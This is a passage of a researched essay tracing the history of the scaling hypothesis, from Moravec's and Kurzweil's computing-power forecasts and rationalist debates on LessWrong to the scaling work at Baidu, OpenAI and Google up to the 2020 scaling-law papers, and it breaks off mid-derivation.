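# The scaling hypothesis in rationalist writing and its spread among AI builders

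## The scaling hypothesis and who believed it before 2019

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that people could build a machine with general intelligence, able to do roughly the whole range of human mental work, by training a very large neural network of a simple kind on enough varied data. They would not need a deep theory of thought. The idea is decades old, but for most of that time few AI researchers took it seriously. It became well known after May 2020, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-3 and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the model's abilities were strong evidence for the hypothesis.

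Gwern (the surname rarely appears) belonged to a loose circle of writers around the web forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and its dangers, started the forum in 2009 to discuss how to reason well, with much attention to probability, cognitive bias and the risk that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. Its readers and those of related blogs make up the rationalist community. Gwern trained as a writer by editing Wikipedia, lived on about $12,000 a year and published long essays on a personal website, on subjects as varied as Borges, psychedelics and machine learning.

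Before 2019, most of LessWrong's leading writers did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, and neither did Gwern, although the site has since published a lot about large models. The early believers were a roboticist, an inventor and a future founder of the AI company DeepMind, who based their arguments on the price of computers.

### Networks, tokens, loss and compute

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next units. The weights are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size. GPT-3 had 175 billion. To set the parameters, a training procedure runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this a huge number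 of times.

A language model is a network that predicts text. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average error of those predictions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 8 bits if it gave it 1/256. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) gives losses in bits per character. Blind guessing has a loss of 8, and a model that has learned only how often each letter and space occurs has a loss of about 5. A model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2, and people who guess the next character themselves reach about 0.7.

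Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

### Four claims that people run together

A scaling law is a measurement. Researchers train a family of models of different sizes, record the loss of each and fit a curve, which usually turns out to be a power law such as

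$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b}$$

with *C* for compute. Baidu published curves of this type in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020. With the exponent that Gwern used for GPT-3, *b* = 0.048, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about a tenth. The formula is about loss and nothing else.

The strong scaling hypothesis, as Gwern puts it, is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training ever larger networks, with no further basic invention. A scalable architecture is one that they can apply in much the same way to many kinds of input. The sophisticated behaviour would emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. "The scaling hypothesis", with no adjective, normally means this strong version.

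Gwern coined the name "weak scaling hypothesis" for the position he attributed to DeepMind. Its holders agree that general intelligence will take huge models and computers, but they think someone must still invent the right algorithms and tune them piece by piece, rather like rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. The name is slightly misleading because the weak form of a claim normally follows from the strong form, whereas the weak and strong scaling hypotheses contradict each other on whether the important inventions have already been made.

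*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which exploit computation win in the long run, and by a large margin. People quote it more often than any other argument as a statement of the scaling hypothesis, although it isn't one. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), based his conclusion on seventy years of AI research. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of chess or speech into their programs. This helps for a while and feels satisfying, but then progress stalls, and a cruder method with far more computing power overtakes them. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, search combined with self-play did the same in Go twenty years later, and statistical methods beat hand-built phonetics in speech recognition. Sutton's explanation is economic. Researchers plan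 a project as though the supply of computation were fixed, but its price falls exponentially, and far more of it becomes affordable in only slightly more time than the project takes.

All of that could be true even if the strong hypothesis is false. Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess machine, fits the bitter lesson, but nobody thinks a Deep Blue a million times larger would hold a conversation. Sutton advises researchers to look for methods that scale, but he does not claim that they already have all the methods they will need. Someone who believes only the weak hypothesis could agree with the whole essay. His examples also leave some room for human insight, since he grants that modern vision networks still build in convolution, the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

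A scaling law could hold perfectly even if the strong hypothesis were false and general intelligence never arrived. Suppose a model's loss is 1.00 bit per character, and ten times the compute lowers it to 0.90, as the scaling law predicted. The larger model may reason better, or it may have memorised more surnames, football results, street addresses and standard legal clauses. The loss would fall by the same amount either way. By Gwern's own figures, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" instead of guessing at random lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and blunders like having a dead character speak ten sentences later add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. These figures show how easily a model could get the whole improvement from trivia without getting better at the hard cases.

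Gwern listed this among the reasons for doubt, along with the worry that training might require more text than exists. The opposing argument is what he called the pretraining thesis, which holds that a model that predicts text as well as a person does must have learned what the person knows and how the person reasons. That may well be right about a model that has reached the human level of loss, but it leaves open whether anyone can afford the computer needed to reach that level.

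### Moravec's arithmetic

Hans Moravec argued for the importance of raw computing power long before there were scaling laws. As a robotics student at Stanford, he was trying to get a computer to see, but the computer was far too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI researchers misunderstood their failures and that what they lacked was computing power. He reasoned that intelligence could not be very hard to construct, because it had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, comparing his colleagues to people trying to derive the perfect aeroplane from first principles without an adequate engine.

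He estimated how far computers fell short. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye takes in about ten images a second, and he guessed that the visual cortex is thick enough for a thousand successive layers of simple operations such as edge detection. Together these imply 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-point image. The PDP-10, the standard mainframe in AI laboratories at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation. Matching human sight would therefore take 1.6 million PDP-10s, which he cut to 100,000 on the grounds that a good program could skip some of the work. For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond, and estimated that matching them would take about a million PDP-10s.

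The cost of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and Moravec expected the new microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. In 1976 a million dollars would buy about a thousand small machines, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. In ten years the same money should buy the equivalent of a million of them, so Moravec expected hardware equal to a human brain in about 1986.

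Moravec's famous date, the 2020s, came later and from better data. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, whose function was by then fairly well understood. It detects edges and motion about a million at a time, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated its capacity at 100 million MIPS. As a check, he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of a brain, and thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target. But he argued that nobody would use a $20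 million machine to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

His estimates moved a good deal over the years, as he set out himself in a short memoir, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| When Moravec made the estimate | Computing power of the brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about a million PDP-10s | $1 million worth of linked processors | about 1986 |
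| End of the 1970s | about 1 trillion operations a second | a supercomputer | about twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 100 trillion | a $1,000 computer | the 2020s |

The forecast's key input rose a hundredfold while its date hardly moved from the 1980s on, which may make a reader suspicious. Part of the explanation is that computers were getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. The rest is that, with exponential growth, even a large change in the input moves the date by only a few years. An individual AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to run on and needed 200,000 times as much, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. At a doubling every year, that gap closes in about 2016, at eighteen months in 2024, and at two years in 2033. Being wrong about the brain by a factor of ten adds or removes only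 three to seven years. The date is therefore fairly robust for hardware, though intelligence may not arrive with it.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for the blind and early speech recognition software, popularized the same reasoning. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* (2024) traces his forecasts to one simple chart of how much computing power a dollar could buy over time. In 1999 he predicted that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029.

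One of his readers was Shane Legg, then a software engineer from New Zealand. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that he formed his forecast around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He concluded from the book that computation and data would both grow exponentially for decades, and that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He went back to university to study AI, and every December he reviewed his predictions on a blog.

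Legg's most useful post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), came a few months before he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In it he plotted fifty years of supercomputer speeds and extrapolated to 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 (the first machine to pass that mark on the same benchmark did so in 2022). He noted that two good graphics cards already gave a desktop computer 10¹³, and that such cards were speeding up the training of some neural networks about a hundredfold. He considered 2025 the most likely year for human-level AI, with an average prediction of 2028 and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. His forecast has changed little since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent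 chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal" to mean an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

In his 2009 post, Legg wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms." He thought more computing power would help with the search. He also hoped to find the algorithms partly by studying the brain, where neuroscientists seemed close to understanding reinforcement learning but much further from understanding the cortex. The post therefore doesn't support the common description of Legg as a believer in pure scale. When Gwern defined the weak scaling hypothesis in 2020, he described DeepMind's outlook in phrases that match Legg's post word for word.

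### Whether hardware summons algorithms

Within weeks, Moravec heard the obvious objection that a fast computer can still be running the wrong program. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), dated 29 May, survives in Stanford's archives under the initials JMC, which are those of John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser. The writer saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also believed that existing computers could already achieve it if properly programmed. Moravec later recalled McCarthy joking that AI really needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

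A sharper objection comes near the end of the comments. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and merely impractical. If so, they should work slowly on a slow machine. By his own figures, the PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one image in 160,000 seconds, which is under two days. He had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate such a solution.

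I think this hits the sentence it was aimed at.

It weakens the rest of the argument less, because Moravec wanted computing power mainly for experiments. Faster machines would let researchers try many rival schemes and see which worked. At two days per image, a researcher could run fewer than two hundred trials a year, and a program that had to learn to see from a million example images would have needed about five thousand years.

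Moravec's 1998 paper offers some evidence that algorithms do follow hardware. He calculated that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones, and the field stagnated. Once the power began to double every year, reading, speech and driving programs improved quickly. The best programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted, but at 100 MIPS programs that learned their settings from examples did better. In *Ripples and Puddles* he added that the idea that hardware was already sufficient might be plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second.

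Legg's version of the reply is about incentives. As computation and data get cheaper, an algorithm that can use more of both becomes more valuable, so more people look for one. Faster machines also let them search more programs and settle for a less efficient one. This makes discovery more likely but not certain, and neither man could say which algorithm would appear or how much computation it would take. People are still arguing over the objection fifty years later. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes an enthusiastic tribute to Moravec's 1976 essay by the computer-vision researcher Samuel Albanie. The blogger answers that compute is necessary but not sufficient, and that language models are a limited architecture.

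### What the rationalists expected instead

The best-known rationalist writers were closer to McCarthy than to Moravec on this question. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky called the assumption that large computers were the enabling factor for AI very questionable. He thought futurists talked about hardware because, unlike understanding, it is easy to measure. He allowed that enough computing power might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it, which he considered dangerous.

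Late that year Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog from which LessWrong grew. Yudkowsky argued that a single project, perhaps a small one, could find the few deep insights that mattered, build an AI able to improve its own design, and very quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson doubted that a handful of insights could matter that much. He expected progress to come from many small innovations and accumulated knowledge, spread over many firms, and he thought that detailed computer copies of human brains might well arrive first. Neither predicted a plain network trained on a large amount of text. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post from the same exchange, Yudkowsky described meeting someone who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how, and he answered that not knowing how something works cannot be what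 makes it work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, turned this outlook into a research programme. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI sought a mathematical theory of sound reasoning, including how an agent should assign probabilities to statements of logic that it hasn't had time to prove, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. The programme is limited evidence of what MIRI forecast, because MIRI wanted the theory for safety's sake, however AI might arrive, and in 2016 it published a second agenda about systems built with machine learning. Still, people who expected ever larger networks to dominate the next decade would probably have divided their effort differently.

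Jacob Cannell was one of the dissenters on LessWrong. In his 2015 post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he argued from neuroscience that most of the cortex is general learning machinery that becomes specialised through experience. He rejected the view that the mind is a collection of specialised devices that evolution designed one by one. He also argued that deep learning already resembled the cortex in the most important respects. If he was right, far less about intelligence remained to be discovered, and the amount of computation mattered a great deal. Gwern later cited the post when defining the strong scaling hypothesis.

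Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more cautious case in 2016. He used "prosaic" to describe advanced AI that people might build with roughly the techniques they already had, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought this was possible enough that safety researchers should prepare for it, though he didn't claim it would happen, and he noted that it was the one case they could already study in detail. His claim was much weaker than the strong hypothesis, but he took seriously an outcome that much of the older rationalist writing had given little attention.

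### Gwern's doubts and a shared bookshelf

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Gwern Branwen recalled reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and finding it "ludicrous" that a supercomputer equal to the brain would somehow produce the correct algorithm. He thought algorithms required deep insight and difficult mathematics. He still followed the argument through Legg's blog, and began to reconsider after neural networks started winning image-recognition contests in the early 2010s. His view changed gradually as data sets and models grew and researchers moved from one graphics card to two and then eight, and kept finding new uses for the networks. He considered GPT-3 the crucial test.

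Earlier writing gives this memoir some support, though memoirs tend to tidy up the past. The 2020 essay already contains the same admission of error and dates the scepticism to 2004. "gwern" also commented under Legg's 2009 post, having logged the supercomputer prediction on a public website so that someone could score it later.

That comment page is a small piece of evidence about who was reading whom. Carl Shulman, another writer well known among rationalists, also pressed Legg there on how he could be so confident when other experts disagreed. Legg had other ties to rationalists. His doctoral thesis had won a $10,000 Canadian prize named after the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, and in 2011 he gave his 2028 forecast in an interview on LessWrong. He has also said that he has known Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, since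 about 2005, and that they talked on and off about the safety of advanced AI.

The shared reading goes back further still. Moravec's 1998 paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later the author of the best-selling *Superintelligence*, circulated the abstract by email that March (Bostrom, 1998, *ANNOUNCEMENT*). Legg got his forecast from Kurzweil about eight years before LessWrong existed, and he held to it while, as he told TIME in 2023, the eminent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought he was "pretty crazy". Kurzweil's books also helped draw Jan Leike, later a leading researcher at Anthropic, into the field. If a forum writer and the founder of a laboratory share a view about computing power, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have got it from Moravec and Kurzweil. Anyone who claims that the forums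 influenced the laboratories has to rule out the second explanation first.

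## How Baidu, OpenAI and Google came to bet on scale, 2014 to early 2020

Moravec and Kurzweil argued from the price of computers, but researchers at Google, Baidu and OpenAI came to believe in scale mostly because they had made their own networks bigger and seen the results improve.

Andrew Ng was one of the first to bet on scale. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter to readers from December 2024, he recalled that Yoshua Bengio advised him against it around 2008, when Ng was a professor at Stanford, and told him to invent new algorithms instead. Two members of Ng's group, Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, had plotted the accuracy of several kinds of model at increasing sizes, and every kind became more accurate as it grew. Ng says this diagram was the main reason he went ahead and started Google Brain, a research team inside Google, with scaling up as its first goal. In 2012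 the team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores, and one of its units learned to respond to cats in stills from YouTube videos.

### Sutskever's tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view as a student in Toronto. Most researchers then believed that nobody could train a ten-layer network from a random start. In 2010 another student, James Martens, did it with an improved training method. Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that his own view dated from that result. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and their teacher Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a large network, and Google hired all three.

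In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post of January 2015, Sutskever explained why he expected such networks to keep working. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and people recognise a face or understand a spoken word in about a tenth of a second, so the neurons involved can fire only about ten times in sequence. A ten-layer network also does ten steps in sequence, each with many units working at once. If artificial units are roughly as capable as neurons, then a large ten-layer network with the right weights can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. He called this only a plausible hypothesis, since real neurons might be more powerful. The network would have to be large, but the brain's limited size implied that it would not have to be impossibly large.

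He then estimated how much data it would take to find that setting. If each of a network's *N* parameters takes up 32 bits, there are at most 2³²ᴺ different networks of that size. By a 1984 theorem of Leslie Valiant's, a network that does well on its training examples will do about as well on new ones once the number of examples exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of possible networks. That comes to 32*N* examples, or perhaps 4*N* if most of the bits are noise. A bigger network would therefore need proportionally more data, and a network with enough parameters and enough data would probably solve the problem.

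Others at Google, including Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, shared his confidence. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a firsthand account of remarks by both men, reported that they expected large ten-layer networks to match people at any perception task that takes a tenth of a second. Both admitted that the evidence was empirical and that theory hardly explained it.

Sutskever's best-known statement of the idea comes from a December 2014 conference talk on machine translation, where he said that with a very big data set and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". The paper behind the talk, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, 2014), describes one network that turns an English sentence into a list of numbers and a second that writes the French sentence from those numbers. When he returned in 2024 to collect an award for the paper,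 the investment firm Radical Ventures credited it in *Radical Reads* with the first outline of the scaling hypothesis.

In 2015 Sutskever had a scaling argument about perception, but he had not yet found the kind of training that would extend it beyond perception. In his slides, which Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) used for a Toronto course in *Success is the only possible outcome*, success is guaranteed if the *labelled* training set is large enough, meaning one where people have supplied the right answer for every example. Nobody has a labelled training set for general intelligence. A model like GPT-3 learns from raw text, which was then a branch of unsupervised learning, and in his January 2015 post Sutskever called unsupervised learning "completely mysterious and incomprehensible". That August, in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said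 he could not articulate what researchers wanted from it. He was also still asking how to get more out of less data.

### Smooth trends at Baidu

Dario Amodei came to AI from biology. According to a 2025 profile in Big Technology, he joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014, after it had given Andrew Ng $100 million to build up AI research. In a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his task was to make the best speech recogniser possible, with plenty of data and graphics cards available. He thinks this was lucky, because a young academic has to find an idea that looks new, whereas he could try obvious changes, such as adding layers, training for longer and using more recordings. Each change improved the results in a very regular way.

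At first Amodei assumed this was a peculiarity of speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI opened in December 2015, he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn" if researchers clear the obstacles. Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and he says he kept finding it in other work until 2017, including video games and robotics.

Baidu's December 2015 paper on its Deep Speech 2 system, with Amodei as first author, documents the speech part of this memory. It reported that word errors fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in training data. The model's size stayed the same, so this was a scaling law for data alone.

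His former colleagues at Baidu tested how general it was. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, chose good existing models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into pieces, starting with a thousandth of the data or less and roughly doubling each time, and searched for the model size that did best on each piece. The experiments used about fifty years of graphics-card time. On all four tasks the error followed a power law

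$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

where *m* is the amount of training data and the exponent *β* is negative. The steepness differed greatly from task to task. The last column of the table follows from the exponent, since halving the error takes 2^(1/|*β*|) times as much data.

| Task | What counts as error | Exponent *β* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 9 times |
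| Speech recognition (Deep Speech 2) | wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation, German to English | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Language model, by character | loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language model, by word | loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data. Language was the least promising of the four by this measure, but it had the most regular curves and by far the most raw data.

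Better designs moved the curves down without making them steeper. Two different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and so did two training methods for predicting characters. Small improvements in design were still valuable because the curves were shallow, even though the similar exponents might seem to support the view that cleverness matters little. The better of the two training methods lowered the loss by about 5%, and at that exponent a team would otherwise need about 70% more data to get the same gain.

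Hestness and colleagues wanted to help companies plan, and made no claim about general intelligence. They wrote that new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", while data and computing power are lower-risk investments whose return a company can estimate beforehand. They expected every curve to flatten eventually, at an error that no amount of data can remove. They also saw a flat stretch when there was very little data. Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object did no better than guessing.

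### The big blob of compute

Amodei left Baidu for Google Brain, stayed ten months and joined OpenAI in 2016. There he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that its thesis was that clever new techniques matter very little and only a few things matter much. "I think I listed seven of them," he said, and went through them from memory.

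Three of the seven are the amount of computing power, the amount of data and the length of training. The fourth is the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range. The fifth is an objective that can keep rewarding improvement indefinitely, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning. The last two concern normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking out of control during training.

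This is very close to the strong scaling hypothesis, and Amodei wrote it well before Gwern's essay. It is also broader, because he meant the document to cover OpenAI's robotics and games projects at the time as well as language models.

The document's date is uncertain. Amodei placed it in 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He added that Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better because the essay appeared in March 2019. He may have been thinking of when his colleague Alec Radford was building GPT-1, which he also placed in 2017, or he may be off by a year. Either way, he wrote the document before the forums took up GPT-2 and GPT-3.

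In the same interview, Amodei said that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he gave it about even odds, which he thought was much higher than anyone else did. In the 2023 interview he admitted that after GPT-3 he had wondered whether making models bigger was still the best use of effort, since they seemed to have grasped the essence of language. Amodei now runs a company whose value depends on scaling, so he gains from having foreseen it, and these admissions of doubt make the rest of his account somewhat more believable.

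OpenAI's most expensive test of scale in those years was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five compete in matches that last about 45 minutes, and players see only part of the map. Many researchers thought reinforcement learning would need new ideas, such as a way to plan in stages, to handle such long games. OpenAI used a standard algorithm and a fairly plain network, and had the program play the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. It lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI reported that training had taken about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 would need. The company concluded that existing algorithms could do much more than people had assumed if they ran at sufficient scale. But OpenAI Five could only play Dota 2, a game with a clear winner and a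 simulator that can supply unlimited practice matches.

Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez made the argument public in May 2018, in a blog post titled "AI and Compute". They estimated the computation used to produce the best-known AI results since 2012 and found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every three and a half months. If they had doubled every two years, as is usual for computer chips, they would have grown about sevenfold. Most of the difference came from companies buying more chips and running them in parallel for longer. Hernandez and Amodei recognised that cost would limit the trend, but thought it could continue for some years and advised people to prepare for much more capable systems.

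### Paying for it

Emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its leaders already connected progress with the size of their computers in mid-2017, when Sutskever sent Musk, then the main donor, an update on the Dota project. He estimated that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly, and very little from running many small ones. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster let researchers run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university group could keep up with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of graphics cards on a single experiment a hundred times larger. He wanted ten times as many cards within a month or two.

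This is better evidence than any interview, since Sutskever wrote it at the time to get a larger budget he needed. But people who want a larger budget tend to conclude that budget is what matters. His argument also has little to do with language, because in 2017 OpenAI was scaling reinforcement learning, and the case for spending came first from its work on Dota.

In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, wrote to Sutskever, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change. He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a charity, set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars, much of it on computing.

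Microsoft supplied the first billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive provider of cloud computing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had explained the thinking in a 12 June email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, which became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had at first dismissed the game-playing programs of OpenAI and DeepMind as stunts, but became "very, very worried" when he looked into what separated Microsoft from Google in training language models. Microsoft's engineers had taken about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, because their computers were inadequate. In that time Google had put BERT into its products and moved on to larger models. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain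 why he wanted to do the deal.

All of this required people at Microsoft to believe only that larger language models made better products and that Google was ahead, not that a big enough network would become generally intelligent.

### Larger models at Google, Nvidia and Microsoft

Google's engineers had already been building very large networks. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google Brain described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They divided most of it into thousands of small networks, called experts, and trained a gate to choose a few of them for each token. This let them add many more parameters while keeping the computation per token about the same. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls GPT-3 the largest neural network ever trained, by more than a factor of ten, which is true only if networks of this type are excluded.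 GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token, so its parameter count isn't directly comparable with theirs.

| Model | Company | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google | January 2017 | 137 billion, of which each token uses a small part |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
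| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |

The companies had various motives. Nvidia sells graphics cards, and its engineers used Megatron-LM to demonstrate how to spread one model over 512 of them by splitting the arithmetic of each layer among several cards. Microsoft used Turing-NLG partly to demonstrate new software for spreading models over many cards. The model's developers also wrote that models with more parameters and more varied training text did better at new tasks, even with fewer examples to learn from.

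Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google took the most systematic approach with T5. They put every language task into the same text-in, text-out format so that they could compare dozens of design choices fairly. They also tested how best to use four times as much computing power by trying a bigger model, longer training, and combining the outputs of several models. All three helped, and a bigger model helped more than longer training alone. The 11-billion-parameter version came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of hard reading tests. It still needed further training on labelled examples of each task, so it was not yet the general learner that the strong hypothesis describes.

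Human raters judged whether each reply from Meena, a chatbot, made sense and was specific to the conversation. Across many versions of the model, their ratings correlated strongly with how well the model predicted the next token. This result encouraged people who hoped that a lower loss, meaning better prediction, would bring better behaviour, although sensible small talk is a long way from general intelligence.

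### Three power laws

OpenAI's researchers made the most careful measurements. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large family of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly every later language model. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI, and Amodei guided the project. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting parameters that only translate tokens into numbers and back. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and others had upvoted, and some models were trained on as little as a thousandth of it.

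They found three formulas for the loss *L*, in nats per token. Each formula depends on one quantity and applies when the other two are large enough not to limit the model's performance.

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the compute in petaflop/s-days, when used most efficiently. The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how one cuts text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

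For one petaflop/s-day of compute, the third formula gives a loss of 2.66. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.891, which lowers it to 2.37. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from about 7% to a bit over 9%. Each further tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, so the absolute gains shrink while the compute required multiplies. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

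Within wide limits, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network did matter. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running memory. These kept up with transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind further in. The result therefore supports scaling an architecture that works, once someone has invented it. They also tested the models on books and Wikipedia, which differ from the training text. The loss there was higher by a nearly constant amount, but it fell in parallel with the loss on text like the training data, which suggests that the models were learning something about language in general.

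For a company, the most important result was how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.73, where *C* is the amount of compute, and the amount of data only to *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore make its model more than five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

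This looks odd next to the exponents. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that data has the larger one, 0.095 against 0.076, which seems to favour more data. The answer lies in how quickly large models learn. When text is plentiful, the loss after *S* steps of training is roughly the sum of two terms:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

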